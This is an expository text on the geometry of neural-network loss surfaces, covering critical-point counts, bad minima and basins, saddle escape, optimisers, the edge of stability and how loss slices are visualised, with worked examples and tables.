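Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count critical points instead of regions. They consider networks with smooth activation functions and a task that needs at least $r^*$ hidden units for zero error. They assume that with exactly $r^*$ units, the only solutions are one network and the copies made by swapping its hidden units.

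Copying hidden units turns a critical point of a narrow network into lines or higher-dimensional flat sets of critical points in a wider one. Let $G(r,m)$ be the number of such sets that one critical point with $r$ units produces in a network with $m$ units. Each of the $m$ units must take one of the $r$ incoming weight vectors, and each vector must appear at least once, so

$$G(r,m) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}(-1)^{r-i}\binom{r}{i}i^m$$

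The number of flat sets of solutions, $T(r^*,m)$, is larger, because a solution can also contain idle units. These form groups with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero, so they have no effect on the output. Adding up the cases with $u = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ idle units gives

$$T(r,m) = \sum_{u=0}^{m-r} g(u)\,\frac{m!}{u!\,(m-u)!}\,G(r,m-u)$$

where $g(u)$ is the number of ways to sort $u$ idle units into groups. It is 1 when there are none, and otherwise it is the sum of $G(j,u)/j!$ over every possible number of groups $j$ from 1 to $u$.

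Idle units are the reason solutions become more common relative to bad critical points as a network widens. The slope along an idle unit's outgoing weight is $2\sum_i e_i f(z_i)$. At a solution every error $e_i$ is zero, so the slope is zero whatever the unit's incoming weights are. At a critical point where errors remain, the slope is zero only for special incoming weights, so training can usually reduce the error by changing an idle unit's outgoing weight.

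Suppose a task needs four hidden units. At width 4, the solution's units can be arranged in $4! = 24$ ways. A critical point with three units must use one of them twice, so there are 3 choices of unit and 12 arrangements for each, or 36 in total. At width 5, a solution can copy one of its four units (240 arrangements) or leave the fifth unit idle (120), for a total of 360. The critical point with three units has only 150 arrangements: 60 that use one unit three times and 90 that use two units twice.

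| Width | Inherited critical sets, $G(3,m)$ | Solution sets, $T(4,m)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 360 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 540 | 3,720 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 55,980 | 20,479,560 | 0.003 |

When the minimal width is larger, the inherited critical points have a much bigger lead at first. At the minimal width itself, those from a network with one unit fewer outnumber the solutions by $(r^*-1)/2$ to 1, a ratio that Brea and colleagues had already derived. For $r^* = 100$ this is 49.5 to 1. With $h$ extra units, the ratio for critical points from a network $k$ units short of the minimal width is approximately

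$$\frac{G(r^*-k,\,r^*+h)}{T(r^*,\,r^*+h)} \approx \frac{(r^*)^k}{2^k(h+1)(h+2)\cdots(h+k)}$$

when $r^*$ is large compared with $h$ and $k$. The numerator is large because there are many ways to choose which units to copy. Each extra unit makes the denominator larger.

In very wide networks the order reverses, and a simple bound explains why. An inherited critical point gives each of the $m$ units one of at most $r^*-1$ weight vectors, so there are at most $(r^*-1)^m$ arrangements. A solution has $r^*$ vectors to choose from, which allows about $r^*$ to the power $m$ arrangements once $m$ is large, even before we count idle units. The ratio is then at most

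$$\left(\frac{r^*-1}{r^*}\right)^m$$

For $r^* = 100$ and $m = 1{,}000$, that is about 0.00004. The bound assumes that the narrower networks don't have too many different critical points.

Depth moves the ratio further from 1. If every hidden layer has the same minimal width and the same number of extra units, the ratio for the whole network is the one-layer ratio raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. In the example above, three hidden layers turn a ratio of 1.5 at width 4 into about 3.4, and a ratio of 0.15 at width 6 into about 0.003. Adding layers that are too narrow therefore makes the ratio worse.

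Extra units also connect separate solutions. In the exclusive-or network, a third, idle unit lets the other two swap places while the error stays at zero. The third unit takes on the first unit's incoming weights and then gradually takes over its outgoing weight, which leaves the first unit idle. The first unit can then replace the second in the same way, and the second can replace the third. Şimşek and colleagues prove in general that one extra unit per hidden layer connects all the swapped copies of a solution.

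### Why the counts don't measure difficulty

The flat sets that Şimşek and colleagues count have zero volume, like lines in a room, whether they consist of solutions or saddles. Their number alone doesn't determine how likely training is to reach them or how long it stays near them. Many of the inherited critical points are saddles that training can leave, although some of the sets contain local minima. The counts omit critical points that don't come from copied units. They also omit the channels to infinity, which Martinelli and colleagues found to run parallel to the lines of critical points.

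The ratio of inherited critical points to solutions is a poor guide to whether training succeeds. On a task that needs four units, solutions already outnumber inherited critical points at width 5, yet Şimşek and colleagues found that networks of this width reached a solution from only some of 50 random starts. In another experiment, training mostly succeeded even though inherited critical points still outnumbered solutions.

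That experiment comes from *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026), which studies ReLU networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. The paper fixes all outgoing weights at 1 and averages the error over all possible inputs rather than a finite set of samples. The bad minima fall into families according to how many hidden units point away from the teacher's weight vectors. The remaining units turn slightly to compensate, which brings the gradient to zero and prevents the misaligned units from turning back.

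Huang and colleagues trained networks of widths 17, 18 and 19 to match a teacher of 17 units, using 10,000 starts at each width. At widths 17 and 18, the final errors clustered at the levels that the theory predicts for these families, but at width 19 they were concentrated near zero. For a minimal width of 17, the formulas for $G$ and $T$ give ratios of inherited critical points to solutions of 8, 3.4 and 2.0 at these widths, so the inherited points would still outnumber solutions at width 19. The comparison is loose because the formulas assume smooth units with adjustable outgoing weights. Still, the two extra units seem to have helped much more than the change in the ratio would suggest, probably because they turned many bad minima into saddles. Some families with more wrongly aligned units can remain minima in wider networks.

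Counts of activation regions have a similar weakness, because they describe the region where training starts, and training usually crosses many folds before it stops. Boursier and colleagues also point out that regions vary greatly in size. When they drew starting weights from a normal distribution instead of picking regions at random, the results were broadly similar, though for some kinds of data the surface looked favourable at smaller widths.

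### Bad minima at every width

A ReLU network of any width has a bad local minimum on exclusive-or. At one such minimum, every hidden unit has incoming weights of 0 and a bias of 1, so it is on for all four samples. The outgoing weights are 0, the output bias is 0.5, and the error is 1. After any small enough change to the weights, every unit is still on for all the samples, so the network remains a linear model, and no linear model has an error below 1.

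Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, prove a result for networks of any depth whose activation function has a straight segment, as ReLU does. If every hidden layer is wider than the input and a linear model can't fit the data, the error surface has a local minimum with non-zero error.

The table of exclusive-or regions shows why such minima matter less in wide networks. The network is a linear model in any region where each hidden unit is on for all the samples or for none. With random incoming weights, the chance of starting in such a region is about 31% for two hidden units, 9% for four and 0.5% for nine. Training that starts there may still leave the region before it reaches the minimum.

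Smooth activation functions don't prevent bad minima either. Ding and colleagues prove that, with functions such as tanh and the logistic function, for any width and depth, some choice of targets creates a bad minimum if there are enough samples for the number of inputs and the last hidden layer has at least two units. In their construction, no small change to the weights brings the outputs closer to the targets.

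Random targets would almost never match the ones in that construction. But bad minima also exist for a set of targets with positive volume in logistic networks with one input, one hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as samples. This refutes a classical theorem that such wide networks have no bad minima. With only one or two samples, wide networks with suitable activation functions have no bad minima, so tiny datasets can be misleading.

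### Wide layers remove bad basins

The benefit of width is clearer if we look at basins instead of individual minima. A bad basin is a bounded set of points above the lowest error from which every way out leads uphill. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) proves that, for every continuous activation function, there are no bad basins when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are samples. Exclusive-or has four samples, so four hidden units are enough.

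For many activation functions, if the hidden layer has at least $n$ units, a tiny change to the incoming weights can make its outputs on the $n$ samples linearly independent. Some choice of output weights then fits every target exactly. With the hidden layer fixed, the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the output weights, so it can fall to zero without rising along the way.

We can move from the bad exclusive-or minimum above to the solution without ever raising the error, so the minimum isn't in a basin. Its outgoing weights are zero, so changing the incoming weights doesn't change the error. We can therefore change them until two of the hidden units compute $f(x_1 + x_2)$ and $f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If we then move the outgoing weights and the output bias in a straight line to their values in the solution, the error falls steadily from 1 to 0. Gradient descent can't find this route,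 because the gradient at the bad minimum is zero. Training can therefore get stuck on a flat stretch even when the surface has no bad basins.

Li and colleagues also construct tasks on which a network with $n - 1$ units, one fewer than the number of samples, has a bad basin. This is consistent with Nguyen and Hein (2017), who need only $n - 1$ units in one of the layers in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*. Their networks include a bias, which acts as one more unit, while Li and colleagues leave biases out.

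Nguyen and Hein prove that, in a network with such a wide layer, a critical point is a global minimum if it is non-degenerate and the weight matrices of the layers above the wide one have full rank. Non-degenerate here means that the Hessian for the weights just above the wide layer, possibly together with weights of later layers, has no zero eigenvalue. The proof assumes distinct training inputs, a smooth, strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, and layers above the wide one that do not get wider towards the output.

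No critical point can satisfy that last condition if the wide layer has $n$ or more units. Some change to the next layer's weights then has no effect on any of the $n$ outputs or on the gradients of the layers above, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The theorem therefore applies only to layers with exactly $n - 1$ units. It also doesn't cover the region of bad minima in the 2-3-1 exclusive-or network, because those minima are degenerate.

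*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) covers the case of unlimited data, where no finite layer is as wide as the number of samples. A spurious valley is a connected set of points below some error level that doesn't contain a global minimum. For some activation functions, such as polynomials, a network with enough hidden units has no spurious valleys. For others, some distribution of data creates one at any width. In wide networks, however, these valleys are confined to low errors, and training avoids them with high probability.

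*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) points out that a surface can have spurious valleys without bad minima, or the reverse. A valley whose floor slopes down forever has no minimum, and the flat exclusive-or minimum above isn't at the bottom of a valley. Theorems about the two properties can therefore appear contradictory even when they are consistent.

### Upper bounds on the number of separate pieces

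Topology offers another way to measure how complicated the surface is. The settings of the weights whose error is at most some level $c$ form a set, and the Betti numbers of this set count its separate pieces and its holes of various dimensions. If the surface has five isolated minima with the same error, the set has at least five pieces when $c$ is just above that error.

In *A topological description of loss surfaces based on Betti Numbers*, Bucarelli, D'Inverno and colleagues (2024) derive upper bounds on the sum of the Betti numbers for tanh and logistic networks. With $h$ units per hidden layer, the bound grows like $O(h)^{O(h)}$ for one hidden layer and like $O(h^2)^{O(h^2)}$ for deeper networks. The number of weights grows in proportion to $h$ with one hidden layer and to $h^2$ with several, so the two bounds grow at a similar rate with the number of weights and don't show that depth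 itself makes the surface far more complicated.

The bounds probably tell us little about how hard training is. Swapping hidden units is enough to produce $h!$ copies of a minimum with $h$ different hidden units, and $h!$ grows about as fast as the bound for one hidden layer. Bucarelli and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight and that they have no matching lower bound. Adding a squared penalty on the weights leaves the bound unchanged, but on exclusive-or a stronger penalty clearly reduced the number of minima. The true number of pieces can also fall while the bound rises, for example when an extra hidden unit connects all the copies of a solution.

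### The spin-glass analogy

The idea that bad minima become rare in large networks draws heavily on an analogy with spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions between their atoms. The energy of a spin glass is a random function of very many variables. In the spin-glass model that researchers applied to neural networks, nearly all high-energy critical points are saddles, and the local minima lie close to the lowest energy.

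If each of the 37 curvatures at a critical point of the 2-9-1 network were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, only about one critical point in 137 billion would be a minimum. This estimate is crude, because real curvatures aren't independent, and in the spin-glass model the share of downhill directions depends on the energy.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that nobody has verified that the assumptions behind the analogy hold for practical networks. For example, the analogy treats some quantities as independent that depend on each other in a real network. Nguyen and Hein also call the assumptions unrealistic, and add that dropping some of them gives roughly the result already known for linear networks. The analogy therefore gives us reason to expect many saddles, but it doesn't prove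 that bad minima are rare.

Linear networks have no bad minima under the squared error, but Huang and Deng warn that those with more than three layers can have saddles with no direction of negative curvature. Such saddles are harder to escape because the Hessian can't be used to find a way down.

The review describes the error surface of highly overparameterised networks as having wide, connected valleys rather than many separate basins. It cites a proof that in sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, all the points below any given error level form a single connected set. All the global minima therefore lie in one valley, though folds divide it into an enormous number of activation regions.

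## What gradient descent does on such a surface

A connected valley of solutions helps training only if gradient descent can reach it by following the slope downhill. Progress at each step depends on how steep the slope is and how far from the current point it stays accurate. Folds, plateaus and saddles interfere with progress in different ways.

### Zigzags across folds

A V-shaped minimum is the worst case. In the earlier model with one adjustable number $t$, the slope stays close to −1 or +1 however near training gets to the minimum at $t = 0$, so the steps don't get shorter. With a step size of $h = 0.1$, gradient descent ends up jumping between $t = -0.077$ and $t = 0.038$, where the errors are 1.33 and 1.29, compared with 1.25 at the minimum. With $h = 0.01$, the jumps are less than a tenth as long and the error stays within 0.007 of the minimum. Lowering the step size towards the end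 of training, as is commonly done, removes most of this excess error.

Folds elsewhere on the surface usually hinder gradient descent less. Suppose we start on the valley crease of the exclusive-or slice, at $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.2$, and train only these two weights with $h = 0.1$.

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 1.478 |
| 1 | 0.239 | −0.189 | 1.448 |
| 2 | 0.182 | −0.239 | 1.417 |
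| 4 | 0.081 | −0.205 | 1.361 |
| 5 | 0.034 | −0.187 | 1.345 |
| 6 | −0.010 | −0.230 | 1.318 |
| 10 | −0.247 | −0.230 | 1.206 |

The path crosses the fold at $b = -0.2$ three times, and later the folds at $a + b = -0.2$ and $a = -0.2$, but the error falls at every step. Some of the sideways movement in $b$ is wasted, while $a$ keeps moving down the valley. Crossing the brow at $a + b = -0.2$ helps, because the slope along $a$ rises from 0.44 to 0.62. The descent stops only when it reaches the flat patch with error 1.206, so the plateau is a bigger obstacle here than the folds.

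Folds are more dangerous when the steps are long, because a single step can carry a hidden unit across several folds into the region where it is dead.

### Slow progress on plateaus

On a plateau with slope $g$, each step has length $hg$, so crossing a distance $D$ takes $D/(hg)$ steps. With $h = 0.1$, moving a distance of 1 takes 1,000 steps at a slope of 0.01 and 100,000 steps at a slope of 0.0001. The error falls by about $hg^2$ per step, so a slope 100 times smaller makes the decrease per step 10,000 times smaller.

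The weights can keep moving after the training curve has gone flat. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a network with 819,557 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using 200 passes through the data. Its classification error reached zero by the hundredth pass, but the weights kept moving long distances. Lipton concluded that they were crossing a flat region and had not arrived at a critical point. The evidence is suggestive, but training included weight decay and dropout, which alone can keep the weights moving. The network's cross-entropy could also still fall after every digit was classified correctly.

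### Slow, then exponential: leaving a saddle

The two-weight error $(vw - 1)^2$ has a saddle at $v = w = 0$, with curvatures of 2 and −2. Suppose both weights start at 0.001 and the step size is 0.05.

| Step | Each weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999998 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.9999 |
| 40 | 0.045 | 0.996 |
| 60 | 0.293 | 0.836 |
| 70 | 0.633 | 0.359 |
| 80 | 0.919 | 0.024 |
| 90 | 0.990 | 0.0004 |

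For the first 40 steps the error hardly changes, and then most of it disappears within 30 steps. The weights don't suddenly speed up, however. Near the saddle they grow by about 10% at every step, and the error falls noticeably only once they are large enough. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, give the general rule for a quadratic surface. Along a direction with negative curvature $\lambda$, the distance from the saddle after $t$ steps is

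$$a_t = (1 + h|\lambda|)^t\,a_0$$

where $a_0$ is the starting distance. Starting ten times closer to the saddle therefore adds only about 24 steps in this example. A start with $a_0 = 0$ never escapes, but a random start has probability zero of landing exactly there.

Training can also approach a saddle from far away. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a student network with two ReLU units that learns to reproduce a teacher of the same size. All outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the angle between the teacher's two weight vectors is at most 90 degrees. They average the error over all inputs from a normal distribution, which smooths out the folds that individual samples create. They prove that every critical point where both student units have non-zero weights is either a global minimum or a saddle.

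From small starting weights, both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's units. While the weights are small, the student units hardly affect each other's gradients, so each does best by matching the teacher's average direction. They approach a saddle where both point that way, and separate only later, one towards each teacher unit. If the teacher's units are perpendicular, the calculated error at this saddle is about 13% of the error at zero weights. During training, the error would drop quickly, plateau and then drop again, even though the surface has no bad minimum in this region.

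Li and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from typical small initial weights. For one structured kind of initialization, the time to escape the saddle grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. But Şimşek and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent takes exponentially long to get past saddles, though it does eventually escape.

Şimşek and colleagues also looked for saddles in training runs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In narrow networks, the length of the gradient fell and then rose again while the error was on a plateau, as we would expect if training passed close to a saddle. Wider networks had shorter plateaus. In the widest, the gradient showed a series of small dips instead, possibly because training passed briefly near many saddles. A dip in the gradient can't confirm that a saddle is nearby, because the gradient can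 also shrink on a plateau without one.

### Success rates at different widths

Şimşek and colleagues tested how often training succeeds by training student networks to imitate a teacher network with four hidden units. They trained students of each width from 50 random starts, using 1,681 points on a square grid as data. Only some of the runs with five hidden units reached a solution, but all of the runs with 45 did. In another experiment with a different activation function, all 50 students with ten units succeeded. Width also mattered in networks with three hidden layers, where students slightly wider than the teacher usually failed and much wider ones consistently succeeded.

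Instead of plain gradient descent, the group first used Adam, computing the gradient on the whole dataset, and then switched to a second method that efficiently finds the nearest minimum. This makes it more likely that the failed runs had reached bad minima and were not just crossing a slow plateau. The success rates may therefore differ for ordinary training.

Retraining a small network from new starting weights takes little computation and is an alternative to making the network wider. If a single run succeeded 30% of the time, at least one of nine runs would succeed about 96% of the time. Nine runs at width 5 take roughly as much arithmetic per step as one run at width 45. Repeating the whole training run is rarely practical for large models, so the reliability of a single run matters more.

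There is much less evidence about depth. Freedman trained a 2-9-1 network and a 2-4-4-1 network on exclusive-or, each with tanh units and 37 weights, until the error was below 0.001. Freedman lists the final weights after 5,000 iterations for the network with one hidden layer and after 1,000 for the one with two. With only one reported run of each, the difference could easily come from the starting weights. Since tanh units create no folds, the comparison also can't show whether folds slow training.

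### Why a wider network can be easier to descend

According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, extra width may help partly because a wider network has more ways to represent the same function, and some of them lie on better-shaped parts of the surface.

In the two-weight model, for example, the error is zero at $w = 0.25$ and $v = 4$, and the curvature across the valley there is $2(v^2 + w^2)$, or about 32. If we split the unit into $m$ copies that each keep the incoming weight of 0.25 and share the outgoing weight equally, the network computes the same function, but the curvature becomes $2(16/m + m/16)$.

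| Copies | Outgoing weight of each | Curvature | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 16.3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 8.5 | 0.24 |

Splitting the unit 16 ways allows steps eight times as large. This is a form of preconditioning, which means rescaling the weights to make the surface easier to descend. The paper proves more generally that, at a zero-error minimum with no flat directions before the split, an equal split leaves the product of the non-zero curvatures unchanged but can reduce their average, which makes them more equal. Splitting doesn't always help. If $v = w = 1$, splitting the unit in two raises the curvature from 4 to 5.

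The other reason is that good minima take up more of the space near typical starting weights. Let $P_n$ be the probability that a random start in a network of width $n$ lies within a small margin $\epsilon$ of a global minimum. For one input and one output, the paper derives

$$\frac{P_{n+1}}{P_n} \ge 0.156\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}\rVert_1\,(n+1)^2\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\right)^n\left(\frac{\epsilon}{C}\right)^{1/4}$$

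where $\lVert w^{\text{out}}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the teacher's outgoing weights and $C$ limits how quickly the error rises along the new flat direction. If that sum is 1 and $\epsilon/C$ is one in a million, the right-hand side is about 0.3 at $n = 4$ and 1.3 at $n = 9$. The bound therefore guarantees an increase at width 9 but not at width 4. It can't hold at every width with $\epsilon$ and $C$ fixed, because the ratio would keep growing and a probability can't exceed 1. It is probably best to read it as a result about very small margins.

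Both arguments show that better minima exist but, as the paper acknowledges, not that gradient descent finds them. In experiments with 50 students trained in parallel, the average student's curvatures were nearly as even as the best student's, which suggests that ordinary training often finds well-shaped minima. The curvatures also became more even as width increased in networks trained without a teacher on house prices and photographs, and in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

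### Starting weights, momentum and adaptive steps

The first obstacle in training is the saddle at zero if the starting weights are very small, or saturated units if they are very large. The exponential rule suggests that small starting weights are the milder problem if training runs long enough, because halving them adds only a fixed number of steps, whereas the slope for a saturated unit shrinks exponentially as the weights grow.

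Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the new one, usually with $\beta = 0.9$. On a plateau with a small constant slope, the steps grow to $1/(1 - \beta)$ times their length without momentum, so $\beta = 0.9$ makes the crossing about ten times faster. Momentum also speeds up the escape from a saddle. In the two-weight example, the weights would grow by about 32% per step instead of 10%, and would take about 24 steps instead of 65 to grow 500-fold. In a narrow valley, steps that alternate from side to side partly cancel, while steps along the floor add up. However, the accumulated speed can carry the weights past a minimum. If the gradient is exactly zero, the weights coast for a short distance and then stop.

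Adaptive methods such as Adam give each weight its own step size. Adam divides a running average of the weight's recent gradients by their typical size. If the gradient is tiny but steady, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about $h$ per step whether the slope is 0.01 or 0.0001. This can make a plateau much quicker to cross, but it doesn't help a dead ReLU unit, whose gradient is exactly zero.

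Adam is also a form of preconditioning, since it rescales each weight separately. This works well when a narrow valley runs parallel to one of the weight axes, but no such rescaling can make a diagonal valley round. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* reports that the main directions of curvature at trained minima line up with individual weights more closely than random directions would, which may partly explain why Adam works well in practice.

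### Minibatch noise and the choice of optimiser

Large networks usually train on minibatches, small random groups of samples, so each gradient is a noisy estimate of the true slope. This noise can help the weights leave a saddle. If both weights in the two-weight example start at exactly zero, gradient descent never moves them, but a random push of 0.001 is enough to start the escape shown in the table. However, minibatch noise can't separate perfect clones.

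Noise also affects where training ends. Lipton trained five copies of a network from the same starting weights, each with the samples in a different order. The copies ended far apart, even when they shared the first ten passes of training, by which point the training error was already around 1%. The random starting weights therefore don't determine which minimum training reaches.

Minibatch noise may make gradient descent more likely to settle in flatter minima. Huang and Deng explain that minibatch gradients vary most in the directions in which the surface curves most, so the noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima more easily than out of flat ones. They add that some kinds of random error in the targets can reverse this effect.

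Different optimisers can reach clearly different parts of the surface. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four kinds of small network on handwritten digits, using either stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 images or L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients and here used the whole training set at each step. They trained each network from 75 random starts per method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training error.

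L-BFGS reached much lower training errors than stochastic gradient descent, and its solutions had larger weights and lay further apart. Yu and Morozov also searched for low paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each method. In three of the four types of network, the highest point on the path was lower between solutions from stochastic gradient descent. The exception was the autoencoder, which was also the only type in which L-BFGS didn't strongly overfit, that is, fit the training images at the expense of new ones. When training was stopped at the best point for new images, the two methods performed about equally well on those images.

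Judged only by training error, L-BFGS did best in this comparison. The methods differed in both their use of curvature and their noise, so we can't tell which difference led them to different regions. The barrier heights are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path.

### How the step size limits the curvature

Gradient descent always fails on a quadratic bowl if the step size is above 2 divided by the largest curvature, because the curvature is the same everywhere. But the curvature of a neural network's error surface varies, so training can move to a flatter region where that step size works.

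In the two-weight model with $h = 0.1$, gradient descent can settle on the curve of solutions, $vw = 1$, only where the curvature $2(v^2 + w^2)$ is below 20. Suppose it starts close to the curve, at $v = 3.5$ and $w = 0.3$, where the curvature is about 25. The error is only 0.0025 at first, but each step overshoots the curve by more than the last, and after 11 steps the error is 3.9. By step 18 the error has fallen below 0.0001, and the weights settle at a point where the curvature is about 14.

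Each step multiplies $v^2 - w^2$ by

$$1 - 4h^2(vw - 1)^2$$

so the further the weights are from the floor, the more equal the next step makes them. More equal weights mean a flatter part of the valley. The overshooting thus moves the weights towards a place where it can stop.

Huang and Deng describe how, in larger networks, the largest curvature tends to rise during gradient descent on the full training set until it is close to the limit of $2/h$. It then hovers there, at what is called the edge of stability, while the error goes up and down from step to step but continues to fall over longer periods. They report that theorists attribute the stabilising effect to changes in the curvature as the weights move, which a purely quadratic model of the surface leaves out.

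The step size therefore limits the curvature, and doubling the step size halves that limit. Minibatch noise typically keeps the curvature lower still. However, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the initial rise in curvature happens only if the curvature starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to grow. When we compare the curvature of two trained networks, we should check whether the step size limited it.

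### Measurements on language models

Cai and colleagues tested whether the edge of stability also appears when language models with up to 787 million weights learn from large amounts of text. These models train on minibatches with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the simple limit of $2/h$ doesn't apply. Instead, they took the model at many points during training and simulated further training from each point at different learning rates, using a quadratic surface with the same slope and curvature as the real one at that point.

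At most of these points, the simulation became unstable just above the real run's learning rate. In one example, the real training was stable, and the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Large models therefore often train close to the stability limit, as small networks do. They were no longer close to it when the learning rate was low enough, such as after the usual reduction late in training, or when the batches were very small.

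The group first had to remove the effect of negative curvature to see this limit clearly. Throughout training, every run had directions in which the surface curved downward. On a quadratic surface, the weights would move away exponentially along these directions at any learning rate, as in the first stage of a saddle escape. The real runs stayed stable, so the quadratic approximation must stop being accurate before the weights get far. This also happens in the two-weight example, where the growth slows and stops as the weights approach 1.

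Persistent negative curvature fits the expectation that large networks spend little of their training inside bowl-shaped minima. It isn't evidence that they sit at saddle points, because the gradient isn't zero. The downward curvature was much weaker than the strongest upward curvature, so the surface looked more like a steep-sided valley with a slightly arched floor than a symmetrical saddle.

Cai and colleagues measured curvature, so their results support the small-network findings about step size but don't test those about folds, copied units or success rates at different widths. The limit may also depend on the optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines the limit in models with 22 million to 1 billion weights trained with Muon, which evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix.

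## How slices around a minimum are drawn and used to diagnose training

A training curve plots the error after each step, but it leaves a lot unclear about the surface. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) point out in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* that when the curve stays level for a long time, the weights may be stuck in a flat region, circling a local minimum or moving around a large obstacle. When the curve jumps up and down, the surface may be bumpy, or the minibatch gradients may be noisy. To tell such cases apart, researchers compute the error at weight settings that training never visited, usually near the point where it stopped, and plot the results as a curve or contour map.

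### Slices and projections

A slice through the error surface is the function

$$S(\alpha,\beta) = E(\theta + \alpha u + \beta v)$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed setting of all the weights. The directions $u$ and $v$ are lists with one number for each weight, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how far to move along them. To draw the slice, we choose a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the weights to $\theta + \alpha u + \beta v$ at each grid point, run the training data through the network and record the error. With one direction instead of two, the result is a curve. In the exclusive-or slice worked out by hand, $u$ changes only the weight $a$, $v$ changes only $b$, and the other seven weights keep their values from $\theta$.

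Many papers, including Freedman's, call such a slice a projection. A true projection would give, at each grid point, the lowest or average error over all possible values of the remaining weights, which a slice holds fixed. Plotting the two-weight error $(vw - 1)^2$ against $w$ alone shows the difference (here $v$ is a weight again, not a direction).

| Treatment of $v$ | Error plotted against $w$ | Shape |
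|---|---|---|
| Slice: keep $v = 1$ | $(w-1)^2$ | Bowl, lowest at $w = 1$ |
| Projection: choose the best $v$ for each $w$ | 0, except for 1 at $w = 0$ | Flat, with a spike at $w = 0$ |
| Projection: average over $v$ with mean 0 and variance 1 | $w^2 + 1$ | Bowl, lowest at $w = 0$ |

Only the minimising projection shows that every nonzero value of $w$ belongs to a solution. The averaged projection is lowest at $w = 0$, the only value at which the model can't fit its target. Similarly, the lowest error on the exclusive-or slice is 1.206, although the network can reach zero error with other values of the seven fixed weights.

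A minimising projection needs a separate training run at every grid point, which is probably why nearly all published pictures are slices. Slices still take a lot of computing. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) usually used a grid of 51 by 51 points, so each picture required 2,601 evaluations of the error. A picture for a 56-layer image-recognition network took about an hour on four graphics processors. The data should stay the same across the grid, so that only the weights can change the error. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), for example, uses one fixed batch.

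### Choosing the directions

The choice of directions largely determines what a slice can show. There are five common recipes:

| Slice | $\theta$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single weights | Any setting | 1 for one weight, 0 for the rest | 1 for another weight, 0 for the rest |
| Start to end of training | $\theta_{\text{start}}$ | $\theta_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$ | None |
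| Random directions | $\theta_{\text{end}}$ | Random numbers, rescaled | Random numbers, rescaled |
| Principal components | $\theta_{\text{end}}$ | The direction in which the training path varies most | The perpendicular direction with most of the remaining variation |
| Three solutions | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2 - \theta_1$ | $\theta_3 - \theta_1$, minus its part along $u$ |

Slices along two single weights are the easiest to interpret, because we can trace each fold to a particular unit and sample. A network with nine weights has 36 such pairs, few enough to chart all of them, but one with 37 weights has 666, and one with a million has about 500 billion. These slices also look almost flat in networks with many redundant units. Kordos and Duch explain in *On Some Factors Influencing MLP Error Surface* that many weights then have to change together before the error changes much.

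Plotting the error along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained weights shows whether anything blocks a direct descent. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for seven models, including fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in most of them the error fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had a wide but low barrier near the start. For one generative model, the line crossed a second minimum with high error, which training had passed around.

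The saddle escape in the two-weight model shows what the line adds to a training curve. The curve is level for the first 40 of 90 steps. On the line, both weights equal $t$ and the error is $(1 - t^2)^2$, which falls steadily as $t$ rises from near 0 to near 1, so there is no barrier behind the plateau. The plateau is also short, because the 40 slow steps cover less than 5% of the distance. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a model of this kind, in which weights multiply each other, reproduces the main features of the lines they drew for real networks.

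*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) found more exceptions by measuring the largest rise in error along the line. The error usually didn't rise for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, but it often did for those trained with Adam. Rises were more common when the weights had moved far from their starting values. These networks still trained without much difficulty, so a rise along the line doesn't mean that training had to cross a barrier.

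Changing the weights along the line moves the network's outputs along a path towards the targets. Lucas and colleagues also prove that if the direction of this path turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error must fall all the way along the line, because the outputs never move away from the targets.

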